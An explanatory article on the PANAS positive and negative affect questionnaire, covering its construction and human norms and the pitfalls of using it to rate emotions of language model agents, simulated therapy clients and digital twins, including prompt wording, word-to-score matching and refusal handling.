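# Measuring the emotional state of language model agents with the PANAS questionnaire

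## What the PANAS questionnaire measures

The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) is a mood questionnaire of twenty emotion words. A person rates how strongly they feel each one from 1 to 5, and the ratings add up to two totals, a positive affect score (PA) and a negative affect score (NA). Psychologists use "affect" to mean both mood and emotion. Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988) introduced the scale in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect* to replace short mood questionnaires that they considered unreliable. It became widely used, and Roemer and Medvedev, in *Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS)*, count more than 48,000 citations on Google Scholar. Psychologists use it to follow moods over days and weeks, and to see whether something like a meditation course changes how people feel. Researchers now also give it to language models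 to follow how a simulated or reported emotion changes with events. What a model's scores could mean depends a good deal on how the scores are interpreted in people.

### Twenty words and two sums

The form is a single list with positive and negative words mixed together. The five answers are 1 (very slightly or not at all), 2 (a little), 3 (moderately), 4 (quite a bit) and 5 (extremely). The researcher picks a time frame and writes it into the instructions. Watson and colleagues used seven: right now, today, the past few days, the past week, the past few weeks, the past year, and in general. The time frame changes what the form measures, from a passing mood with "right now" to something close to personality with "in general".

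| Positive word | Place on form | Loading | Negative word | Place on form | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| interested | 1 | .73 | distressed | 2 | .67 |
| excited | 3 | .68 | upset | 4 | .67 |
| strong | 5 | .60 | guilty | 6 | .55 |
| enthusiastic | 9 | .75 | scared | 7 | .74 |
| proud | 10 | .57 | hostile | 8 | .52 |
| alert | 12 | .63 | irritable | 11 | .55 |
| inspired | 14 | .67 | ashamed | 13 | .59 |
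| determined | 16 | .70 | nervous | 15 | .60 |
| attentive | 17 | .52 | jittery | 18 | .60 |
| active | 19 | .61 | afraid | 20 | .70 |

PA is the sum of the ten positive ratings and NA the sum of the ten negative ones, so each runs from 10 to 50. A score of 10 means the person gave every word on that scale the lowest answer. The questionnaire has no total score, but some researchers subtract NA from PA to get a single number, implicitly treating the two as opposite ends of one dimension.

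The loadings in the table come from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few quantities ("factors") that underlie ratings that rise and fall together. A loading shows how closely the ratings of a word follow a factor, with 0 meaning not at all. Watson and colleagues used loadings to choose their words. They started with 60 mood terms from earlier research, three for each of 20 kinds of feeling, and kept those with a loading of at least .40 on one factor. They then removed any term that also loaded .25 or more, in either direction, on the other factor. This left 12 positive and 25 negative terms. Next they dropped "delighted" and "healthy" because both also loaded slightly on the negative factor.

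The team wanted the negative affect (NA) scale to cover a broad range of feelings, so they took two words from each of five kinds: distressed and upset, hostile and irritable, scared and afraid, ashamed and guilty, and nervous and jittery. An early draft also had words for contempt and revulsion, but these added little and some respondents left them blank.

### Why there are two scores

The PANAS scores positive affect (PA) and negative affect (NA) separately, rather than on one scale from misery to joy, because knowing a person's PA helps very little in guessing their NA. Across six time frames, Watson and colleagues found correlations between the two of −.12 to −.23, so the scores share about 1% to 5% of their variance.

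The two scores also vary with different things. In one diary study the team described, 80 people filled in the form every evening for five to seven weeks. On days when a person felt more stress, NA rose and PA hardly changed, while time spent with friends was related mainly to PA. In another, 123 people answered every three waking hours for a week. Their PA rose through the morning and fell in the evening, while their NA had no daily rhythm. These studies are probably the best argument for using PANAS to track mood over time, since they compare each person's scores from one occasion to the next.

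The independence is partly a result of which words made the list, though. Barrett and Russell (1998), in *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*, placed mood words on a map with two axes: how pleasant the feeling is (call it x) and how activated or aroused the person is (call it y). "Excited" is pleasant and activated, "calm" is pleasant and deactivated, "nervous" is unpleasant and activated, "bored" is unpleasant and deactivated. The PANAS positive words sit mostly in the pleasant, activated corner, so the PA scale is roughly x + y. The negative words lean towards the unpleasant, activated corner, so NA is roughly −x + y. If x and y have the same variance, then

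cov(x + y, −x + y) = var(y) − var(x) = 0.

Two such scales come out uncorrelated even if pleasant and unpleasant feelings are perfect opposites. The shared arousal cancels the opposition.

Real data don't fit the algebra exactly. In a study with 316 participants, Barrett and Russell found that PA sits about 45 degrees above the pleasant end of the map and NA about 20 degrees above the unpleasant end. They are therefore 115 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle gives a correlation of −.42. Measurement error makes the correlation look weaker in raw scores. Careless answers weaken any correlation, and acquiescence, the habit of giving high ratings whatever the word, raises PA and NA together. With statistical corrections for such errors, Barrett and Russell estimated the correlation at −.48, and earlier teams had estimated −.43 to −.58. Calling PA and NA "largely independent" is fair for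 the raw scores but overstates how independent the underlying moods are.

### Happy and sad are not on the list

The twenty words do not include "happy", "sad", "calm", "content", "serene" or "depressed". On the map, a word that is pleasant but neutral in arousal would correlate at about −.71 with an idealised negative scale of −x + y, so a rule against secondary loadings of .25 would exclude it. The procedure that made the two scales so distinct therefore also tended to exclude the most common words for feeling good and bad.

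The remaining items mostly describe aroused states. Calm can register only indirectly, as low NA, and gloom mainly as low PA, which Watson and colleagues describe as sadness and lethargy. A person dozing contentedly in a deckchair and a person too listless to get out of bed might both answer 1 or 2 to nearly every item, so their scores could look much the same even though their moods are different.

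Barrett and Russell thought the names "Positive Affect" (PA) and "Negative Affect" so misleading that they suggested new ones, such as "Pleasant and Activated Affect" for PA. They suspected that most users take PA to cover good feeling in general. Researchers studying a fictional character could easily make this mistake, because they would want to detect states like grief and contentment. The word list in PhenX Toolkit's *Emotional State* shows that a longer version, the 60-item PANAS-X, does include happy, sad, calm and relaxed. The PANAS-X also has separate subscales for sadness and serenity.

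### Human norms and reliability

The original norms come mostly from undergraduates at Southern Methodist University in Texas, with some university employees and other adults. Alpha in the table below is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the ratings of a scale's ten items correlate. It approaches 1 when people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly.

| Time frame | People | PA mean (SD) | NA mean (SD) | PA alpha | NA alpha |
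|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right now | 660 | 29.7 (7.9) | 14.8 (5.4) | .89 | .85 |
| Today | 657 | 29.1 (8.3) | 16.3 (6.4) | .90 | .87 |
| Past few days | 1,002 | 33.3 (7.2) | 17.4 (6.2) | .88 | .85 |
| Past few weeks | 586 | 32.0 (7.0) | 19.5 (7.0) | .87 | .87 |
| Past year | 649 | 36.2 (6.3) | 22.1 (6.4) | .86 | .84 |
| In general | 663 | 35.0 (6.4) | 18.1 (5.9) | .88 | .87 |

People report more positive than negative affect in every row. The average student's NA "right now" is less than five points above the lowest possible score, so it has little room to fall. Average PA is 5.3 points higher when the time frame is "in general" than when it is "right now", so any comparison with a human norm has to use the norm for the same time frame.

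Watson and colleagues also had 101 students repeat the questionnaire after eight weeks. The "in general" scores from the two sessions correlated at .68 for PA and .71 for NA. The "right now" scores correlated at .54 and .45. Lower correlations are expected for passing moods, but these are still well above zero, which suggests that people have a usual level that shows up even in momentary ratings.

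Some external evidence also supports the NA scale. In a sample of 398, NA correlated at .74 with a 58-item checklist of psychological distress. Sixty-one psychiatric inpatients averaged 26.6 on NA when rating how they felt "in general", compared with 18.1 in the main sample.

Students are a narrow base for norms. In a 2004 study that Roemer and Medvedev list among the replications, Crawford and Henry gave the form to 1,003 adults who broadly represented the UK population, and published norms from the results. They found that the scales were highly reliable and that demographic differences had only very modest effects on scores. They also rejected complete independence of PA and NA. Their best-fitting model had two correlated factors and allowed extra correlation between words from the same mood group, as one would expect when a scale includes both "scared" and "afraid".

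Other researchers doubt that two factors are enough. Roemer and Medvedev describe a rival model that splits the negative items into "upset" and "afraid", and another that adds a general factor for a tendency to approach or withdraw. In a German replication, both models fitted better than the two-factor model. Kasten, Burgard and colleagues (2019), in *A meta‐analytic investigation of the factor structure of the PANAS*, also reported profound differences in structure between the English original and its translations, and doubted that cross-cultural comparisons are sound. Even in English, some words are harder to endorse than others. New Zealanders need to be higher on positive affect to say they are "proud" than to say they are "interested", possibly because their culture values modesty.

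Change scores are hard to interpret because the 1-to-5 answers are ranks, and one point may not represent the same amount of feeling everywhere on the scale. Roemer and Medvedev reprint a table, based on a New Zealand sample, that converts raw sums into equal-interval units. A rise in PA from 10 to 11 equals 4.26 of those units, while a rise from 25 to 26 equals 0.62. At least for those respondents, a five-point rise from the bottom of the range and a five-point rise in the middle are therefore quite different amounts of change.

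### What "emotional state" can mean for an agent

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is such a model running in a loop with a memory and a role. At each step, a program gives the model a description of the role, some record of what has happened so far, and a new event. The model writes a response, and the program stores it. In most such systems, the network stays the same between steps and only the text changes, so any lasting "mood" has to persist through that text.

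Suppose the agent plays Marta, a shopkeeper, and the new event is that her shop has burned down. The program then presents the twenty words, and the agent rates "distressed" a 5. This 5 could describe at least three things.

The distress rating could be about Marta, who is a character. It would then be right or wrong in the same way as a reader's judgement about a character in a novel, even if nobody feels anything. The story so far supports a 5, not a 1.

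The ratings could instead reflect how the model answers questions about itself. If the prompt leaves out Marta and asks the model how it feels right now, it will still respond with a refusal, a statement that it has no feelings, or twenty ratings. Developers train chat models to talk about themselves in particular ways, and this training can affect the ratings even when the question is about Marta. A model that has learned to sound upbeat may rate Marta, a ruined shopkeeper, as more "determined" than her story warrants.

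The emotional state could instead be something inside the network. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in them, called a probe, that separates, say, happy passages from sad ones. A pattern that the probe picks up might influence what the agent does next, even if no emotion word appears in its answers. But it might equally represent the feelings of Marta's customer, or just the topic of fires.

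The emotion a character feels, the emotion she reports, and the emotion the model's activations track can differ. If Marta is terrified but acts calm in front of the insurance inspector, the right rating for the character is high on "afraid", her own spoken answer might be low, and the activations could track either one or both. A researcher cannot tell from a PANAS score alone which of these it measures.

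The PANAS doesn't show whether a language model feels anything. Watson and colleagues gave the questionnaire to people, assumed that people have moods, and tested how well twenty words capture them. Their reliability figures don't justify making the same assumption about a language model, because a model could get a high Cronbach's alpha just from having learned that "scared" and "afraid" mean nearly the same thing.

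## Deciding whose emotion is rated and which model gives the ratings

Before using the PANAS with an agent, a researcher has to decide whose emotion the ratings describe and which model, called the scoring model, will produce them. The scoring model may or may not be the one that runs the agent. There are three main designs. In a self-rating, the model answers about itself. In a character rating, it answers as someone whose situation the prompt describes, such as Marta the shopkeeper. In an observer rating, a separate model reads a record, such as a transcript, and rates a person who appears in it. All three designs use the same twenty words and the same two sums, so their scores look alike, and papers often call them self-reports even when an observer produced them.

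### The model answers about itself

A self-rating takes the least work. The researcher gives the model the twenty words, asks how it feels right now and adds up the answers. This is the right design for studying how a model describes itself. It can show, for example, whether a new version of a chatbot reports more enthusiasm than the old one, or more distress after a user has insulted it for an hour.

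There is nothing obvious to check a chat model's answers against. Psychologists can't see a person's nervousness directly either, but they can compare the person's ratings with the events of the day, as Watson and colleagues did with stress. When a chat model gives "nervous" a 4, the number might come from its chatbot training, from a hint in the prompt, or from the many people in its training data who described their nerves. Models can also answer differently about themselves than about a person, so a model's self-rating can't replace a rating of Marta.

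A model that answers 1 to every word to express "I have no feelings" scores 10 on both PA and NA. Those scores would suggest extreme lethargy without distress in a person, but the model may just be politely declining the question.

Early work mostly showed that language models could fill in the form plausibly. Tavast, Kunnari and Hämäläinen (2022), in *Language Models Can Generate Human-Like Self-Reports of Emotion*, generated PANAS answers with four variants of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. The largest variant gave the most human-like answers. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 is many generations old. The test was also fairly easy, since a model could produce convincing questionnaire answers and still be very bad at working out how a fire affects Marta. An early forum discussion about giving the PANAS to GPT dates from the same period. Informal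 trials of that kind are even weaker evidence, because people rarely fix the prompt, the model version or the number of repeats.

### The model answers as a character

In a character rating, the prompt describes a person and what has happened to them, and the model answers as that person. Regan and colleagues used a version of this with agents that receive a series of events. The big advantage is that researchers can check the answers against the story. For example, a PA of 45 for Marta just after the fire would clearly be a mistake. Researchers can also show the same story to human readers and compare their ratings with the model's.

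This design fails when the model's usual manner carries over into the character, as with the overly "determined" Marta. The model might also rate how a reader would feel about her, or use information that she doesn't have. If the prompt mentions that Marta's brother started the fire, but Marta hasn't found out, a high rating for "hostile" would describe how she would feel after finding out. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DMT-CBT*, make a related criticism of simulated therapy, where a single model often has access to the private states of both the client and the therapist.

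The model also fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) gives the example of telling a model that somebody is 65, which may also change how the model fills in the person's health, income and retirement. The paper uses the term "unintended confounding" for changing several things this way while meaning to change one. In Marta's case, a researcher who adds that she is a widow, to see how loneliness affects NA, may also make her older and poorer.

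#### Characters based on real people

A digital twin is a character rating in which the character is a real person. The researcher puts the person's earlier survey answers in the prompt, has the model answer new questions as that person, and compares its answers with the person's own. This seems ideal for PANAS, because the person's own ratings provide correct answers to check the model's against, which are otherwise missing.

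Zhang and Ma used the PANAS more narrowly, as one of several outside scales for checking personality scores. In one of their studies, four models (DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b) played 702 Americans who had taken part in repeated surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. These simulated people, or twins, answered a 60-item questionnaire about the "Big Five" personality traits, which include neuroticism and extraversion. Zhang and Ma then tested whether the twins' personality scores had the same pattern of correlations with the outside scales as the humans' scores did. The patterns matched best when the prompt contained either the full survey record or the answers most relevant to personality, and matched less well when it contained less information. This supports using a well-informed twin's personality score as a rough substitute for the person's own score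 when studying links with affect, but it doesn't show that a twin can fill in the PANAS correctly.

Zhang and Ma's other results suggest that a PANAS twin would be poor at telling people apart. In a study with 2,058 participants and 17 decision tasks, the twins' overall accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, depending on the model. But most item-level correlations, which show whether the people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins who gave higher answers, were below .30. For about half of the tasks, the correlations were no better than random answering would produce.

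Profile correlations, which compare the pattern of answers within one person across questions, were much higher. On the PANAS, a twin could do well on this measure just by rating "interested" above "ashamed" for everybody, since most people do. Raw accuracy would also overstate how well a twin predicts individuals. Students in the original norms averaged only about 1.5 per negative word for "right now", so a model that answered 1 for every negative word would often be right without any information about the person.

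The twins also made people look too similar. Zhang and Ma plotted each twin's error (its answer minus the human's) against the human's answer. A slope of 0 would mean that the errors don't depend on the person's answer, and a model that gave everyone the same answer would get a slope of −1. All the slopes were negative, so the twins tended to answer too low for people at the top of the scale and too high for people at the bottom. A twin of somebody in despair would probably seem only moderately unhappy. Correcting the twins with a sample of real answers removed most of the error in average personality scores, but adjusting each item's average did little to improve the item-level correlations.

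The results about time may matter most for a mood questionnaire. Zhang and Ma told the models the date of a survey and what was happening in the pandemic then, and this barely helped. In one test, DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever it was told about either, even though the models usually recognised the information. The answers weren't to PANAS items, but anyone who wants a twin's mood for a particular week should still describe what happened to the person that week rather than rely on the date.

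### Another model rates someone in a record

In an observer rating, a separate model gives the ratings. It might read Marta's conversation with the insurance inspector and rate how Marta feels. One scoring model can then rate records from many different agents, including agents that refuse to fill in questionnaires. The agent also never sees the twenty emotion words, so they can't end up in its memory and affect what it does next. But the scoring model has only the record to go on, so it will miss Marta's terror if she hides it well enough.

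Several teams that build AI counsellors have used this design. They can't easily test an unproven counsellor on people in distress, so they have one model play the client and another play the counsellor, then check whether the client's mood improves. In *CACTUS*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) believed they were the first to use PANAS with an AI client for this purpose. They trained a counsellor called CAMEL to use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps clients question and reframe negative thoughts.

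The CACTUS test used 150 client profiles, each in a positive, a neutral and a negative version according to how willing the client was to cooperate, for a total of 450 cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo played the client. Before the session, GPT-4o rated the twenty emotions after reading the client's intake form, which contains details such as age and the reason for seeking help. After the session, it read the dialogue and rated them again. Lee and colleagues describe this as evaluation from the client's perspective, but every rating is GPT-4o's judgment of the client, and the simulated client never fills in the questionnaire.

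*PanicToCalm* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to panic attacks. Their scoring model based the "before" score on a profile of the attack, which lists the setting and the client's physical, emotional and cognitive reactions, and the "after" score on the full dialogue. They tested seven counsellors, including their own, PACER, on 200 profiles. *MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) used the CACTUS profiles to test a counsellor in which several models draft parts of each reply. *DMT-CBT* (Liu and colleagues) followed simulated clients over a whole course of therapy.

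| Work | Model that plays the client | What the client goes through | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, *CACTUS* | GPT-3.5 Turbo | One CBT session | GPT-4o |
| Lee and colleagues, *PanicToCalm* | GPT-4o | One session during a panic attack | GPT-4o |
| Mandal and colleagues, *MAGneT* | Llama 3 8B | One session of 40 turns | GPT-4o, with Qwen2.5 72B as a check |
| Liu and colleagues, *DMT-CBT* | GPT-4o-mini | Six sessions | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-chat |

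The clients' scores mostly improved. In the CACTUS test, CAMEL raised positive ratings by 1.17 for cooperative clients and 0.65 for uncooperative ones, and lowered negative ratings by 0.49 and 0.10. These appear to be averages per word on the 1-to-5 scale, so the largest would be a rise of nearly 12 points in PA. The other two counsellors in the same comparison also improved both scores in every group of clients. All seven counsellors in *PanicToCalm* improved both scores too. Liu and colleagues found that PA rose and NA fell over the six sessions, more clearly with their own system than with the others they tested.

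Lee and colleagues argue that the CACTUS scores are valid because CAMEL's clients averaged 28.4 on PA and 22.5 on NA, which they consider close to the human means of 33.3 and 17.4. Those are the "past few days" norms, but the CACTUS prompt asks about feelings at the end of a session, so the "right now" norms of 29.7 and 14.8 are a better comparison. PA is close to the "right now" norm, but NA is 7.7 points too high, or about 1.4 standard deviations. It's also unclear why matching the norms would support the scores' validity, since the clients are supposed to have depression or anxiety and should score differently from ordinary students. Experts did check GPT-4o's ratings of the counsellor's skill in this project, but rating the client's mood is a different task.

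### How a score can improve when the client has not

A simulated client's scores can improve even if the client feels as bad after a session as before it, because the scoring model is given a different kind of text each time. Before the session, it rates an intake form that lists the client's problems. Afterwards, it rates a counselling transcript, usually a polite conversation in which somebody offers help and the client thanks them. Language models have also learned from a lot of writing in which therapy helps, and the scoring model can rate the client as slightly better for that reason alone.

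This is easier to see with some symbols. Let B and A be the scores that a perfectly fair reader would give the client before and after. Let b₁ be the amount by which the "before" text and its instructions push the rating up or down, and b₂ the same for the "after" text. The study then reports

change = (A − B) + (b₂ − b₁).

If the client hasn't changed, the first bracket is zero and the whole reported effect is b₂ − b₁.

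This bias may not always favour the counsellor. In the CACTUS test, the "before" prompt already states that the person "received counseling". If GPT-4o treats that as a sign of recovery, the "before" score will be too healthy and the measured improvement too small. The prompt also asks what the person "might have experienced" without making clear when.

Clients' attitudes can also distort the comparison of scores before and after counselling. Judging by the design, each CACTUS client has the same intake form in all three versions, so the "before" score can't reflect whether the client is cooperative or sarcastic, but the dialogue does from the client's first line. A sarcastic client can therefore seem to benefit less from counselling than a cooperative one when they differ only in the attitude they started with.

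#### Signs of the problem in the published scores

*PanicToCalm* has the most suspicious numbers. One of its counsellors, CBT-LLM, used no recognisable technique in 56% of its turns, and GPT-4o gave it 1.31 out of 5 for stabilising the client. Yet GPT-4o also rated the client's negative emotions 1.21 points per word lower after these sessions, which would be about 12 points of NA. CAMEL scored 2.70 for stabilising clients, about twice as high, but its clients' negative ratings fell by only 0.97. That was the smallest fall of any counsellor, and half of the largest, which was PACER's 1.94.

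The scoring model may not be responsible for all of that shared improvement. Panic attacks pass, and the profile describes the client at or near the worst moment. GPT-4o also played the client, and it may have calmed the client down regardless of what the counsellor said. In the CACTUS project, Lee and colleagues noticed that AI clients tend to be too positive and agree to try whatever the counsellor proposes. If so, the observer has correctly read an improvement that is in the transcript, but it came from the model playing the client.

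There is also evidence that the scoring model's ratings depend on content, rather than simply marking everybody as happier after therapy. In *PanicToCalm*, ratings for "distressed" and "scared" fell sharply while "hostile" hardly changed, which makes sense for a panic attack. "Strong" and "proud" rose most.

*MAGneT* reports the clearest exception to the general improvement. With uncooperative clients, positive ratings fell by 0.15 per word after its sessions, compared with 0.01 for the strongest rival. Mandal and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o, the judge, gives lower ratings because CBT challenges these clients, who then say more negative things. They asked psychologists to compare these sessions, and the psychologists preferred MAGneT in 26 to 31 of 34 comparisons, depending on the aspect of counselling.

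That is good evidence about the counselling, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o misjudged the clients' mood, because a useful session can leave somebody upset. It would also be a mistake to accept the PANAS scores that favour a counsellor and blame GPT-4o for those that don't. A researcher who wants expert opinion of the session should ask for it from the start.

In *DMT-CBT*, the treatment script can itself influence the ratings. In the sixth session, the script has the therapist review the earlier work, reinforce the client's progress and prepare for relapse. A reader would infer progress from that session even if the client had said very little. Liu and colleagues call the scores "affective proxies" and warn that the evaluation can become circular when language models both generate and judge the sessions.

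#### Rating sessions that should not help

Most comparisons in these papers are between counsellors. This cancels any rating bias that is equal for all of them, so the ranking may be sound even when the size of the improvement isn't. But the bias could easily differ between counsellors. For example, Lee and colleagues trained PACER to close each session with a positive and supportive message, and a scoring model might give a cheerful ending too much weight.

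Switching to a different judge model is only a partial check. Mandal and colleagues got the same overall ranking of methods from Qwen2.5 72B as from GPT-4o. In *PanicToCalm*, PACER still won direct comparisons when Gemini 2.0 both played the client and judged the sessions. These results make it less likely that a counsellor scores well with only one particular model. But all of these models were trained on the same kinds of stories about therapy, so their ratings could reflect the same expectation.

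A better control is a session that shouldn't help. The researcher could write a failed session, in which the counsellor keeps misunderstanding the client and the client leaves feeling just as bad. This still looks like therapy, so if the scoring model's ratings improve, they reflect the expectation that therapy helps. The researcher could also write an irrelevant session, in which the same two people spend forty turns sorting out a parking permit, to test whether any polite conversation improves the ratings.

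If b₃ is the push from the control transcript, and the client in it hasn't changed, the control produces a change of b₃ − b₁. Subtracting this from the counselling result leaves

(A − B) + (b₂ − b₃).

The bias cancels only if the two transcripts shift the rating by the same amount. The parking permit transcript probably won't raise the same hopes as a therapy session, so the failed session is the more important control, though both are worth running.

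An even simpler test needs no session. The researcher gives the scoring model the same intake form twice, once with the "before" instructions and once with instructions stating that a session has taken place. Any consistent difference comes from the instructions. The researcher can also base both ratings on the same kind of text, such as the client's first five and last five lines, and present the excerpts in random order without saying which came first. This gives an uncooperative client a fair starting score and removes the cue for which rating should show progress. It won't correct for an overly agreeable client, so the failed session is still necessary.

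### Choosing a design

| Purpose | Design | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how a model describes its own mood | Self-rating | Trained ways of talking about itself, and denials scored as low mood |
| See whether an agent's character reacts sensibly to events | Character rating by the model that runs the agent | The model's own manner, and facts the character doesn't know |
| Predict a real person's answers | Character rating from that person's data, checked against their real answers | Good average accuracy that hides poor discrimination between people |
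| Judge how someone in a transcript seems to feel | Observer rating by one fixed model | Feelings that the person hides |
| Test whether counselling improves a simulated client's mood | Observer rating, with failed and irrelevant sessions as controls | Improvement that comes from the scoring model or the simulated client |

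## Writing the prompt and scoring the answers

Once a researcher has decided whose emotion to rate and which model will rate it, they need to write a prompt and a short program. The prompt describes the situation, names the respondent and the time frame, defines the five scale points, lists the twenty words and sets the format of the reply. The program matches each number to its word, checks that nothing is missing, and adds up the PA and NA scores. Each step is simple, but a mistake in any of them can change the scores more than a serious event in the situation, such as a shop burning down.

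*Can Generative Agents Predict Emotion?* (Regan, Iwahashi and colleagues, 2024) includes the full prompt that agents received after each part of a short story. Some parts of the prompt are worth copying, but others cause trouble.

### A published prompt, part by part

The prompt opens with the rule "You can only reply the numbers from 1 to 5." The situation comes next, then a request to indicate "the extent of your feeling" for each emotion, and then the five scale labels. The twenty words follow, which the program shuffles every time to reduce order effects. The prompt ends with two instructions to the model, that its score should generally "not be all ones" and that its answer should be "realistic and reasonable".

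The labels are the best part of the prompt because they define all five points and keep the original wording, so a 3 means "moderately" for the model, as it did for the people whose answers produced the norms. *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2023) introduced EmotionBench, the collection of 428 upsetting situations from which Regan and colleagues built their stories. An example prompt in that paper uses different labels, including "A fair amount" for 3 and "Much" for 4. Those labels would work for comparing one model with another, but the original ones are safer for comparing a model with human norms.

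The prompt is much less clear about whose feelings the model should rate. For an agent with memories, the situation slot holds a passage that compares the new event with earlier ones. This passage is about "a man" who plays football in a park in one published example and "the individual" in another, but the question asks about "your feeling". The model could reasonably rate the feelings of the footballer, someone watching him, or itself. Huang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by telling the model to imagine that it is the protagonist. They also rewrote their situations in the second person and replaced vague words with concrete ones, such as "somebody" with "your classmate".

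Regan and colleagues' prompt also has no time frame. The model's answers probably describe "right now", but in a five-part story they might sum up the whole day. Without a time frame, it is also unclear which human norm to use.

#### The instruction against all ones

The sentence about all ones is probably there to stop the model from answering 1 to everything as a way of denying that it has feelings. But a calm agent should give 1 to most or all of the negative words. Read strictly, the instruction only rules out giving 1 to all twenty words, but a model might apply it to the negative words alone and raise "nervous" and "irritable" to 2 just to vary its answers. That would add two points to NA without any change in the situation.

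This doesn't always happen. In one of the forms that Regan and colleagues print, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated all ten negative words 1 despite the instruction. A researcher can measure the instruction's effect on a particular model by running the same calm situation with and without it. I would be surprised if it helped, though, because a researcher can easily notice and investigate twenty 1s but may mistake twenty invented ratings for real data.

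The request for a "realistic and reasonable" answer is vaguer, and may push the model towards what a typical person would say. A typical answer would be wrong for a character who takes the loss of her shop unusually well.

#### A revised version

For a character rating of Marta, the prompt could read:

> You are Marta, who runs a small shop. This morning you learned that it burned down overnight. Answer as Marta, using only what she knows at this point. How strongly do you feel each of the following right now? Use 1 for very slightly or not at all, 2 for a little, 3 for moderately, 4 for quite a bit and 5 for extremely. You may use any number as often as it fits. Reply with one line per word, giving the word, a colon and a whole number. If you can't answer, reply only with "decline". [The twenty words, in a new random order.]

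An observer rating also needs a rule for feelings that never come up in the transcript. If Marta's conversation with the insurance inspector gives no hint of guilt, the scoring model could give "guilty" a 1 or guess from what people in her position usually feel. Both policies are defensible, but they can produce different scores. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, tested 880 combinations of model, wording and scoring method on 189 interviews. Telling the models to rate only explicitly reported symptoms lowered the median share of people who screened positive for depression by 27 percentage points.

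In Lin's results, digits also worked better than letters as answers. Lin reversed the order of the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", and kept the interviews and symptom descriptions the same. The share of people who screened positive changed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by up to 85. With digits, the summed ratings were also better at ranking people with a positive screen above people without one.

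### Keeping each number with its word

Regan and colleagues give the model a shuffled list of words and ask it to reply with only numbers. The program therefore has to record the order of the words on each form, and the model has to follow that order exactly. They don't explain how their program matched the numbers to the words.

Suppose the true scores are PA 40 and NA 10, with a 4 for every positive word and a 1 for every negative word. The program shuffles the words but then scores the reply as if they were in the standard order. Each scale now gets ten numbers picked at random from the twenty, so its expected score is

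10 × (40 + 10) / 20 = 25.

On average, a cheerful, untroubled agent now appears to have equal positive affect (PA) and negative affect. About four in five individual forms would give a PA of 22, 25 or 28.

Measured changes over time are also distorted. If bad news moves the true scores to PA 15 and NA 35, the twenty ratings still add up to 50, so the expected scores stay at 25 and 25 and don't show the change. If the news lowers PA to 20 and leaves NA at 10, both expected scores fall to 15, and the agent seems to have become less distressed.

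With no situation in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 42.3 on PA and 22.9 on NA in Regan and colleagues' study. These averages are too far apart for the ratings to have been randomly matched to items on every form, which would have made the averages nearly equal. A mix-up on some of the forms is still possible, because it would only have narrowed the gap.

A model can also misalign its ratings with the scoring key by skipping a word. The printed version of the prompt alternates strictly between positive and negative words. If the model skips the first word and rates the other nineteen, every rating moves up one place, and the rating for each negative word is scored under a positive one. Counting the ratings would catch this, unless the model also added an extra one at the end.

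The simplest remedy is to have the model return each word with its number, as in the revised prompt. The program then looks up each word, such as "nervous", by name, whatever its position. It should accept a form only if it contains all twenty words exactly once, each with a whole number from 1 to 5. Testing the whole procedure on one plainly good event and one plainly bad one before the main run would also help, since a lost key would make the two sets of scores look too similar.

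### Refusals and incomplete forms

Some models don't complete the questionnaire. Regan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the ratings because GPT-4 "failed to score the emotions". They don't say whether it refused, wrote a paragraph or left out words. Huang and colleagues got PANAS scores from GPT-4, so the failure was probably due to the prompt, the settings or the model version. Regan and colleagues' prompt didn't tell the model to imagine being the protagonist, which may have contributed. A model may be more likely to decline if the question seems to be about its own emotions.

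Switching to another scoring model is legitimate, but the results are then the new model's ratings. It's better to try a clearer prompt first, and to report how often each model declined.

A refusal is missing data and shouldn't be scored as twenty 1s. Dropping it without reporting it can also distort the results if the model refuses more often after terrible events. For example, if the correct NA is 20 in 80 milder situations and 40 in the 20 worst, the true average is 24. If the model refuses to answer in all 20 of the worst, dropping them gives an average of 20, and scoring them as all 1s gives 18. Both methods make the agent seem calmer than the correct scores would.

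If the model doesn't rate every word, a sensible rule is to repeat the whole form up to a fixed number of times, say three, and record it as missing if ratings are still absent. The researcher should set this rule before seeing any scores and report the number of missing forms for each type of situation. Repeating the whole form is better than asking only for a missing word, because the model would then rate that word without the other nineteen in the prompt.

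Many services can force a model's reply into a fixed format, which prevents most parsing errors, but a model that can't decline has to make up twenty numbers. The format should therefore include an option to decline, or the researcher should run some forms without the fixed format to see how often the model refuses.

### Adding up the totals

The program should add up the twenty ratings and store them along with the totals. Regan and colleagues' paper shows why. It prints all the ratings for four forms, from an example in which an agent sees pictures of a man playing football in a park and then a picture of the empty park. One version of the agent gets context from its memories and the other doesn't.

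For the empty park, the agent with context gave 2 to irritable, distressed, upset, jittery and nervous, and 1 to the other five negative words. That makes 15, but the printed total is 13. Adding up all four forms gives the following:

| Form | PA printed | PA re-added | NA printed | NA re-added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third picture, with context | 37 | 37 | 11 | 13 |
| Third picture, without context | 36 | 36 | 13 | 14 |
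| Empty park, with context | 31 | 31 | 13 | 15 |
| Empty park, without context | 21 | 21 | 9 | 10 |

All the PA totals are right, and all the NA totals are 1 or 2 points too low. One NA total is printed as 9, though the lowest possible score is 10. Leaving out one word's rating on each form would produce errors of this size, but leaving out the same word each time would not explain all four errors.

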